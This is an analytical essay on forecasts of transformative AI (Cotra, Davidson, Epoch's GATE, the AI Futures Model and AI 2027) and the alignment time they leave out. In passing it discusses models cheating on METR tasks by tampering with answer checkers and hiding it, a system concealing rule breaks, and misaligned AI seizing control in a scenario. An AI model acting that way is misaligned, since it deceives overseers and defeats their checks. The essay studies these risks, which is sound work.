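In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with probabilities of roughly 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title so that nobody would think the world was safe until 2040.

The first reason Cotra gave in the two-year update was that she had changed her mind about what a system had to be able to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research work would be enough, because the resulting systems would then build the more general ones. In her simplified example, if human researchers needed ten years to produce an AI scientist and AI developers made them ten times faster, the job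 would take one year.

Her definition of transformative AI hadn't changed, but the capability she expected to trigger it had become easier to reach. She also thought training over short horizons was more likely to be enough, and that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Given the trends above, that correction alone moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier.

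Cotra was surprised, however, that companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models, and she took this as some evidence that turning a capable model into economic impact was harder than she had believed. A commenter suggested instead that large companies were holding models back for fear of social harm and bad publicity, and that making a model fully safe in that sense might greatly slow its release. In her post, Cotra did not estimate how much of the delay was due to safety.

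She did raise the possibility that alignment research could progress very fast, with fairly limited AI systems doing much of the work in the few months or the year before systems capable of taking over the world arrived. She wasn't sure how realistic this was. Alignment could take little time if it worked, but otherwise the faster route to transformative AI would have left human researchers less time to solve the problem.

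In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra argued that developers need alignment and control techniques good enough to make them comfortable relying on their AI systems' work in this way. Without those techniques, either people check everything and progress slows, or they stop checking and give the systems the power to take over. A forecast that assumes a large speed-up from AI systems doing research therefore also assumes something about how much checking their work needs.

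Her dates have moved earlier again. In an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she said her timelines were similar to his but a year or two slower at the median, which implies a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. The 2020 calculation gave about 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the milestone in the exchange was substantially weaker than transformative AI. One participant thought that using transformative AI as the milestone would add about two years to their own median.

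### What the forecast got wrong

By 2026 the original median looked about twenty years too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Later measurements put the annual improvement at about 200%, or a factor of three.

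Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two to three years because researchers had been working directly on that narrow benchmark, and she expected slower progress on a transformative task. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered, than on easy ones.

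Alexander draws on John Crox's 2025 review of the Full Takeoff Model, which extends Cotra's model. Using figures from Epoch AI, Crox found that effective compute (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) was growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. Alexander says the two forecasts had expected a factor of 3.6. With the new figures, the extended model gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a more critical reply, argues that estimating the computation AGI requires was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks that the high and low anchors cancel out and that the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date by itself. Nobody can settle this disagreement about the computation required until someone trains a transformative model.

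Neither of them criticises the forecast for leaving out alignment time. Including it would have pushed back a date that now looks too late already. Correcting the growth rates also weakens one of Shah's reasons for expecting alignment to get easier, because researchers have only ten years to work on it before 2030, rather than about thirty before 2050.

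## The Full Takeoff Model and the delays it leaves out

Cotra's calculation doesn't account for AI systems speeding up the research that leads to better ones. A 2023 Open Philanthropy report by Tom Davidson adds this effect. His Full Takeoff Model takes the computation needed for training from Cotra's anchors and estimates when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between these two points.

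Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, but turning the wrench doesn't. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. (World output is about $100 trillion, half of it pays for labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.)

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

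Davidson tracks the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms. If all three terms doubled in a year, effective compute would grow eightfold.

His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute as AI able to do 20% of them. That is four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps like that, or roughly five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and IQ in humans gives about two orders of magnitude. Neither comparison is evidence about whether alignment gets harder along the way.

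AI then speeds up its own development. If it takes over half the tasks in a research project, the researchers can concentrate on the other half, and the project gets at least twice as much done. In general, automating a share *s* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if human investment alone drives progress, but about five if AI also does research and enlarges the economy that pays for it.

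To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. In the median run, full automation became possible in 2043. The 10th percentile was 2029 and the 90th was 2100 or later. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff was 2.9 years. When he made the median training requirement 100,000 times smaller, the date moved to 2033 and the takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

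These dates are now mainly of historical interest. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040, while newer data on computation and algorithms give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, consistent with Crox's 2030. Updating the model for faster growth brings the date forward but doesn't add any of the delays that were missing in 2023.

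### What "could readily automate" allows for

Davidson's use of "readily" sets two conditions:

- It would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI performs the task in practice.
- They could make those changes within one year if they made this a priority.

To readily *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it.

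The forecast date falls at the start of that year. Suppose a system that could do an insurer's claims work appears in March 2043, and the insurer would need ten months to connect it to the company's records, set its permissions and test it. Claims work counts as readily automatable in March, even if the insurer never starts. Any alignment work done in those ten months comes after the milestone. So even if all the remaining alignment work fits inside the year, it could finish up to a year after the forecast date.

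Some of it would fit Davidson's definition. The insurer could limit which files the system opens and have staff check a sample of its decisions, and the developer could retrain the system to correct the faults the staff found. The definition doesn't mention alignment, but "engineering" is broad enough to cover these steps.

Making a system robustly aligned might not fit within the year. Showing that serious failures happen less than once in 10,000 tasks takes roughly 30,000 tasks in a row without one. If each task lasts an hour, a company could run thousands of copies at once and finish quickly. But if the task is managing a two-year construction project, no trial could finish within the year. The company would have to rely on simulations, shorter tasks or an understanding of how the system works. If that evidence depended on research nobody had done yet, prioritizing adoption wouldn't be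 enough.

Read literally, the definition would then delay the milestone. If organisations couldn't safely hand a task over to AI within a year, however hard they tried, that task wouldn't be readily automatable, so AI couldn't yet readily automate 100% of tasks. On this reading, the forecast would include all but the last year of alignment time, at least where mistrust made adoption unprofitable. But a firm might still profit from adopting a system whose failures mostly hurt other people.

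However, the calculation uses the effective compute in the largest training run to determine which tasks AI can perform, then checks whether there is enough computing power to run the copies. It departs from the literal reading because it never checks whether a year would be long enough to make the system trustworthy. As with Cotra's formula, raising the compute threshold wouldn't fix this if developers lacked time to study a finished system.

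### Delays outside the calculation

Davidson acknowledges that the model ignores the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, along with other delays. In the model, AI starts on a task as soon as it can, and the people it replaces move to other work at once. The model also leaves out the supply of training data and environments, which could slow progress if it were hard to expand.

A delay in deployment can also delay later capabilities, because early systems can't help build their successors until developers put them to work. In Davidson's simple version of this feedback, the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks AI can't yet do. The results below combine this rule with his figure of 12 years without automation. The two-year pauses are hypothetical, and developers keep training new models during them.

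| Use of AI in research | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Throughout | 4.8 |
| None for the first two years | 5.3 |
| A two-year break once AI can do 60% of tasks | 6.1 |
| Never | 12 |

Keeping AI out of research for two years at the start delays full automation by only about six months, because the early systems don't speed up research much. The same pause later delays it by about 16 months. A safety delay of this kind therefore postpones the next capability milestone by less than its own length, and the effect depends heavily on when the delay happens. Stopping the training of new models as well would cause a longer delay.

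Davidson doesn't expect long lags in AI research or chip production. Neither deals directly with customers, so he expects less regulation and public resistance. He also thinks lags will be longer for weaker systems than for stronger ones, which would shorten takeoff. Organisations have to rearrange jobs around a system that can do only part of the work, whereas a more capable one can take over the whole job.

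Alignment could have the opposite pattern. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as systems surpass the people overseeing them. If so, the longest delays would come near the end of takeoff, which is also when keeping AI out of research adds the most time, by the arithmetic above.

### The adjustment by judgment

In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson adjusts the model's results to reach his final forecast. He makes takeoff about 30% longer in general to allow for lags in using AI for AI research, lags in moving staff to new work, and laborious development work that the model omits, such as gathering data. He also adds about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because capabilities might improve in a sudden jump.

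| Percentile | Model (years) | Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The two adjustments offset each other at the median, so it hardly changes. Lengthening takeoff by 30% would by itself have raised the median from 2.9 years to about 3.8. Davidson therefore allowed most of a year for the missing delays, although the small change in the median could suggest that he considered them trivial.

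He says this allowance includes "standard processes of testing and iterative deployment". Iterative deployment means releasing a system in stages and fixing problems as they appear. He explicitly excludes an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution about catastrophic risks, such as delaying deployment by more than six months.

Six months is an illustration, not a strict cut-off. The nearly two months between OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra and its release of GPT-6.2 Astra would fall well below it. A two-year delay to establish that a finished system was robustly aligned would be far above it, and Davidson's forecast leaves out delays of that kind. He also doesn't say how much of the 30% is for testing and how much is for data or staffing, so readers can't use it to estimate alignment time.

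The exclusion makes sense for some readers. A government deciding whether to slow AI development, for example, needs to know how fast it would go otherwise. But Davidson's dates are conditional on nobody trying to slow it, so a reader who expects such an effort has to add the delay separately.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Even with the adjustment, these figures describe what Davidson calls capability takeoff, which ends when AI *could* replace all human cognitive labour. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI changes the world, for example by raising economic output. He expects impact takeoff to be slower in general because caution and other obstacles will delay deployment, though competition may shorten the delays in strategically important fields.

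An important exception is that a system well above human intelligence might remove the obstacles itself, by speeding up deployment or by disempowering the people in its way. Much of AI's impact could then come suddenly, soon after such systems exist. If they were misaligned, the deployment delay would have ended without anyone having solved alignment.

People can misjudge how much warning they will have if they measure an early stage of AI by its economic impact and a later one by its capability. Suppose AI could add $10 trillion a year to the economy from 2030, and a system able to overpower humanity could exist from 2033. If firms take four years to adopt the earlier system, the $10 trillion appears in 2034, a year after the dangerous system. Davidson thinks the real interval between the economic impact and the dangerous capability will be many years shorter than the model predicts, and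 plausibly negative. A government that waited to see the economic effects before funding alignment research could start too late.

There may be little time after AGI either. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would follow in less than a year unless people deliberately slow down, mainly because AGI would multiply the labour available for software research more than tenfold. If robustly aligning the first AGI took two years and its developer kept building more capable systems in the meantime, superintelligence would arrive before an aligned AGI did. Adding two years to the AGI date would correctly predict when that first system was aligned, but by then it would no longer be the most capable one.

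### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, uses Davidson's gap in effective compute. If full automation took 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and the gap were four orders of magnitude, AI would begin taking on new tasks at 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP and could do roughly half of all tasks at 10<sup>34</sup>. With median settings, the model gives AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

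GATE includes several kinds of friction that the simpler calculations lack. Costs rise disproportionately when the supply of computing hardware expands quickly, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. Users can set the model so that investors are uncertain whether full automation is possible, which tends to reduce early investment. Users can also choose whether workers whose tasks are automated move to other tasks immediately or never work again. These frictions affect how fast the economy builds AI or adapts to it, but none delays the use of a finished system. AI can start contributing to output in a task once a training run is large enough for that task.

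Safety doesn't affect the planning either. GATE calculates the choices a benevolent planner would make to maximise people's consumption over time. In the model, AI misbehaviour never reduces output, so the planner has no reason to hold back a capable system. The paper acknowledges that the model cannot represent companies' strategic decisions to withhold or accelerate deployment, and it leaves rules that restrict automation in particular occupations, such as law, for future versions.

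The closest thing to a safety measure is an optional cap on large training runs, which users can apply to simulate regulation. Capping the largest run at a fixed level of effective compute would stop the share of tasks AI can do from rising, but the economy could keep using AI for the tasks it can already do, and could run more copies. The cap would therefore represent a ban on more capable models better than time spent aligning an existing one.

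A modeller could represent alignment time by delaying AI's contribution to each task until some years after AI became able to do it. With a three-year delay, AI's work on tasks it could first do in 2034 would start adding to economic output in 2037. Later capabilities would probably slip too, because the planner in GATE funds chips and research out of that output and would have less reason to invest early if returns took three years to arrive. How far they slipped would depend partly on how heavily the planner discounted the future.

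## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Epoch AI based their estimates of the computation needed for full automation on comparisons with the human brain. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland base theirs on the measured performance of recent AI systems. They are best known for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about how AI might develop over the next few years. In December 2025 they published a new calculation, the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, mostly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By November 2026 they had moved their forecasts earlier again because of new evidence.

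### Three stages

The model calculates how quickly a leading AI company can hand over the development of its own software to AI. The AI Futures Project divides this process into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The starting point is METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The forecasters extend the trend and choose a horizon long enough to replace a company's programmers. The model then allows for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.
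2. **Automating research judgment.** Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. The forecasters call this skill "research taste". The stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when coding becomes automatic, or if its taste improves quickly.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research. Useful ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, but AI also gets better at finding them.

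The third stage accelerates if each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes less time than the one before. With Lifland's median settings, and if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first took six months, four doublings would take 32 months. In 17% of the simulations, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last. At a ratio of 0.7, the same four doublings would take 15 months. Growth in computing power shortens both periods. Lifland's own forecast gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

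None of the three stages includes a period for checking whether a new system is aligned. The forecasters have since added other delays. In August 2026 they began counting the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which slowed the predicted takeoff somewhat. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, also set a minimum of six months between automated coding and expert-level AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. A mandatory safety test would have a similar effect, but he did not mention one.

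### What each milestone requires

| Milestone | What the system has to be able to do | Resources allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All of an AI company's coding, as productively as its human programmers working without AI | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate coding, and direct research as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best researcher | 1% of the company's computing power for directing research |
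| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
| Superintelligence | Automate 95% of those jobs, with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional | The same as for TED-AI |

All four are tests of performance. Each test places the system in the present day, so a system built in 2029 has to do the work that people do now, even if their jobs have since changed or disappeared. A system counts as TED-AI if it can do any 10% of present-day jobs at once using half of the AI computing power in the United States.

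The three months of preparation are similar to the year in Davidson's definition of "readily automate", but leave even less time to test the system's behaviour and correct its faults.

### Whether a misaligned system would pass

The forecasters treat alignment as separate from these milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and they warn against using a misaligned one to build its successors. A system can therefore meet their definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher without being aligned.

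A misaligned coding system would still fail if it refused assignments or damaged the company's programs, because it would be less productive than the staff it was supposed to replace. But the office model from earlier, which breaks a rule once in several thousand assignments and hides the violation, would lose very little productivity. So would a system that worked well until it had enough power to resist correction.

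The coding milestone can be reached without the company trusting its AI to work unsupervised. The company would have to prefer losing all its programmers to losing its AI, but it could have that preference and still employ hundreds of people to check the AI's code for sabotage, and require a person to approve every change the AI makes to a program.

The definitions of TED-AI and superintelligence also leave out one job in 20. As with the Forecasting Research Institute's 90% threshold, the excluded jobs could be the ones where trust matters most.

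### How cheating enters the data

Misbehaviour can affect the forecast earlier in the calculation, because METR has to decide how to score a model that cheats. A model cheats if it passes a task by illegitimate means, such as tampering with the program that checks its answer. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a different treatment of cheating, and did not consider any of them robust.

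The table extends each figure to a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, assuming that the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon in June 2026 | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | December 2028 |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | January 2028 |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | June 2027 or earlier |

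The scoring rule alone moves the date by about 18 months. By comparison, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, and at the same doubling time that change moves the date by only about six months. (The dates in the table are illustrations. Kokotajlo's requirement is for 80% success, which is stricter than the 50% METR uses for its headline figures.)

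Counting cheating as failure includes some alignment time in the forecast. If developers spend a year teaching their models not to cheat, the trend is lower that year than it would otherwise have been, and the extrapolated date is later. This applies only to cheating that METR detects, so a model that learned to hide its cheating would get the same score as one that had stopped.

Discarding the runs means assuming that developers will eventually remove the cheating without losing time or capability. It may also overstate the model's ability, since models could be more likely to cheat on tasks they can't do honestly. Counting the runs as successes measures the ability to get a passing result. Some passes may show real skill, such as finding a flaw in a computer system, but they don't show that the model could have done the assigned work.

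The choice of scoring rule matters less for a forecast if cheating affects every model's score equally, because the whole trend then moves up or down and a forecaster can adjust the required horizon to match. If newer models cheat more than older ones, however, the scoring rule also changes the trend's slope, and the error grows with every year of extrapolation. The highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, so a forecaster who ignored the problem could easily mistake a rise in cheating for a rise in ability.

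### Measuring the speed-up at work

Forecasting from time horizons had another weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They therefore added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, and gave coding uplift the most weight.

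Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a five-month doubling time for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

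Uplift reflects more of the effects of misalignment than a test score does, because uplift falls when programmers have to spend time checking an AI system's work. But the measurements of uplift are weak. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another that came into use about seven months later. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low.

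Halstead used this method to consider how alignment could delay the milestone. The AI Futures Project reports his view that "epistemics and alignment" could plausibly become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder. Such problems have already reduced uplift, so the trend includes their effect. But if technical skill is of little use without trustworthiness, and trustworthiness improves more slowly, uplift could grow more slowly than it has so far.

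In Kokotajlo's version of the calculation, increasing the doubling time from five months to seven would delay the milestone by eight to nine months. Halstead did not estimate the delay separately. After weighing several considerations, some of which pointed to an earlier date, he lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Part of that reduction accounts for alignment, but only for failures that make the system less useful to a company's programmers.

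In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam thinks that the gap between tests and work is much larger than these forecasts allow. He argues that test designers favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messier. According to Naam, the length of the real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A forecast based on completed work would probably give a later date and include more of the time needed to make systems dependable, but it would also include delays unrelated to alignment, such as those caused by missing data or unclear instructions.

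### As fast as is technically feasible

Since August 2026, all the project's forecasts have been conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". The forecasters say this excludes, for example, government intervention to slow down AI. It also excludes voluntary safety delays, such as OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026, because a company that chooses to wait isn't going as fast as it can.

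The condition excludes delays that developers choose for safety, but not the time they need to get a working product. Suppose a company could finish training a Superhuman AI Researcher in March 2028 but spends six months studying an earlier model first. The forecast is for March, even if everyone expects the company to wait until September. But if the system can't do research in March because it keeps inventing results, the company has to fix that fault before it has a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the forecast should include the time this takes.

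Earlier forecasts from the project are harder to interpret. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He had moved the median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress, neither of which is a safety delay. But the supplementary documents implied that the forecasters were also adjusting for non-technical slowdowns. The forecasters later acknowledged that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. It is therefore unclear whether the long tail to 2085 includes a moratorium, and the difference between a December forecast and an August one isn't a reliable measure of how much safety delay the forecasters expected.

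The forecasters edited those documents to match the new condition. They consider a forecast that assumes full speed more informative than one that tries to account for how likely different amounts of slowdown are. As with Davidson's forecast, readers who expect a slowdown have to add the delay themselves.

The August version of the model can also simulate one kind of deliberate slowdown. It explicitly represents the leading model's training, so the forecasters can reduce the computing power available for AI development and see how much later each milestone arrives. They developed this feature while working on a policy proposal called Plan A. The simulation estimates when capabilities would arrive under that policy, but not whether researchers would use the extra time to solve alignment.

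### The newest medians

The forecasters revised their dates sharply in November 2026, after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that it was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone sped up progress by about 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

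| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date in the August row is later than his April date only because it is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build than the Automated Coder he forecast in April. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had become slightly shorter. Lifland's change between August and November comes from thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, which quotes him. The forecasters' probabilities that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

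These medians come from several calculations, none of which adds time for alignment. Their results differ by more than a year. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A linear extrapolation of the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work gave mid-2028, although staff may overestimate it.

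The new forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, the forecasters call for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies followed that advice and no Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong, because it assumed no slowdown.

The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR also measured the pace of progress by scores on well-specified tests. Faster progress on such tests is therefore evidence that the capability date is approaching, but it is little evidence about the aligned date.

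### The two endings of AI 2027

The project's scenario includes a slowdown for alignment in one of its two endings. The endings diverge in late 2027, when the leading company, OpenBrain, has a superhuman AI researcher and evidence that the system is misaligned. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the system to build its successor, and misaligned AI eventually takes control from humanity. In the slowdown ending, the company restricts the system and then shuts it down. It returns to an older model, brings in outside alignment researchers and trains new systems whose reasoning people can read. This works within months, and OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence in 2028.

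The superhuman AI researcher arrives on the same date in both endings, because the company builds it before deciding what to do about it. A forecast for that milestone would be equally correct in either ending. The endings differ only in later dates, because the slowdown delays superintelligence. Under the condition the forecasters adopted in August 2026, their distributions cover the pace of the race ending. They leave out the months OpenBrain spends on alignment in the other ending, because those months are a choice to go slower.

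Those months are also a poor estimate of how long alignment would take. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that specific hypotheses can be useful even when each one is unlikely. The slowdown ending describes a case where the researchers quickly find a method that works. It doesn't give a probability that they will, or a range of times for cases where they need longer.

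Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the period of rapid self-improvement) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, and that other members had later medians. It suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly. If progress were slower, researchers would have more time to work on alignment before facing OpenBrain's decision. They would also have more time if a company stopped earlier than OpenBrain did, but a forecast that assumes full-speed development excludes that possibility too.

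## How much time alignment might add

None of these forecasts gives a figure for alignment time. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a minimum in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. He compared two projects with the same ideas about how to build AGI and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of building an aligned system. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project will normally take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. He meant serial time, the time from start to finish however many people work at once.

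| Corner-cutting project | 50% longer | Two years longer | Minimum for the careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | 4.5 years | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| 4 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 15 years | 12 years | 12 years |

For any project that lasts four years or more, the minimum delay is two years. Someone who accepts the claim therefore doesn't need to know exactly when work on AGI began, as long as it began at least four years before it was finished.

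If both projects start together, the gap between their finishing dates roughly equals alignment time. But a 25% chance of success is a low standard, because nearly three in four such projects could fail and none would need good evidence that its system was aligned. Robust alignment should take longer than Yudkowsky's minimum, if his estimate is right.

### Why a careful project might be slower

Yudkowsky bases most of his case on comparisons with other fields. Engineers check a space probe with unusual care because nobody can correct it after launch. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, with several rounds of review. Surgeons would probably work much faster if they were operating on large plants and could lose one in ten. Yudkowsky thinks development normally takes at least 50% longer when a system has to be safe, work in conditions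 nobody can test beforehand, or avoid even one catastrophic failure. An aligned AGI would have to do all three.

He also lists work that only the careful team would do. The team would build monitoring tools and have people approve the system's major decisions, so the system could act no faster than they could review it. After a surprise, the team would stop and look for the cause instead of trying patches until the system ran again. Because nobody knows in advance which part will fail, the team would have to strengthen all of them.

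These comparisons make it plausible that alignment adds time, but they only weakly support a particular number. NASA's hundredfold figure is a cost, and a project can cost far more without taking much longer. Yudkowsky gives no development schedules for his examples, so the 50% is his judgment of what is usual. He was also writing for people who already accepted that intelligent systems don't automatically have good goals and that alignment is not trivial. Someone who expects ordinary training to produce well-behaved systems would reject the claim because they don't share the second assumption.

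His comparison is also hard to apply to real companies, because none of the leading ones cuts every corner. Suppose the reckless project would take three years, the careful one 4.5, and a real company four. A forecast based on that company already includes 12 of the careful project's 18 extra months, so only six should be added.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, described possible delays in more detail in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in July 2017. He imagined a team that could have its AI improving itself within a year if the team ignored the risks. The team wants an alarm that goes off when the system has certain kinds of thought, but can't read the system's internal language. The team tells the system to consult people at important moments, but the system asks far too many questions or far too few. Making the system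 hard to trick or blackmail takes many months of redesign and retraining. Soares doesn't total these delays, and he warns against treating the list as representative. The list's introduction says a careful developer would need to reach AGI with more than a year's lead over less careful ones.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Soares has also argued that calendar time limits alignment research more than the number of researchers does. In his illustration, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. The table assumes only one person can work on a piece at a time.

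| Researchers | Years until all the research is finished |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 184 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 25 |

With 40 researchers, four each take a long piece and the other 36 each complete five short ones, so everyone finishes after 25 years. With 184 researchers, 180 finish the short pieces after five years and have nothing left to do, but the other four still need 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, the research finishes a year before AGI arrives and alignment time is zero. If someone brings AGI forward by two years, the research finishes a year after AGI arrives, even if that person also completes all 900 years of short pieces. If AGI is ten years away, alignment time is 15 years. Under these assumptions, alignment time grows by a year for each year AGI arrives before year 25, so the aligned date stays the same.

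Soares thinks that researchers can study the behaviour of existing systems largely in parallel. He expects finding the right concepts for thinking about minds to be serial and much slower, and compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity. He calls the figures a toy model, though he considers 25 years fairly fast for this kind of conceptual change.

The illustration shows what would follow if alignment contains long serial pieces, but it isn't evidence that alignment contains them. More researchers can also try more approaches at once, which makes it more likely that one of them finds the right idea early. Developers may be able to align a system by testing and correcting it, without first developing a theory of minds, much as people built working steam engines before they understood thermodynamics.

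### Costs in money and costs in time

Researchers often speak of an "alignment tax", which markovial's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra developer time or computing power an aligned system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system makes it useless. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting companies and governments to bear the tax and doing research that lowers it.

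A large alignment tax doesn't have to mean a long delay. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team, separates lost performance and development costs from the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. If an aligned model needs two attempts at every task to match the unaligned model, it costs twice as much to run, which is a performance tax of 100%, but customers could still get it without delay.

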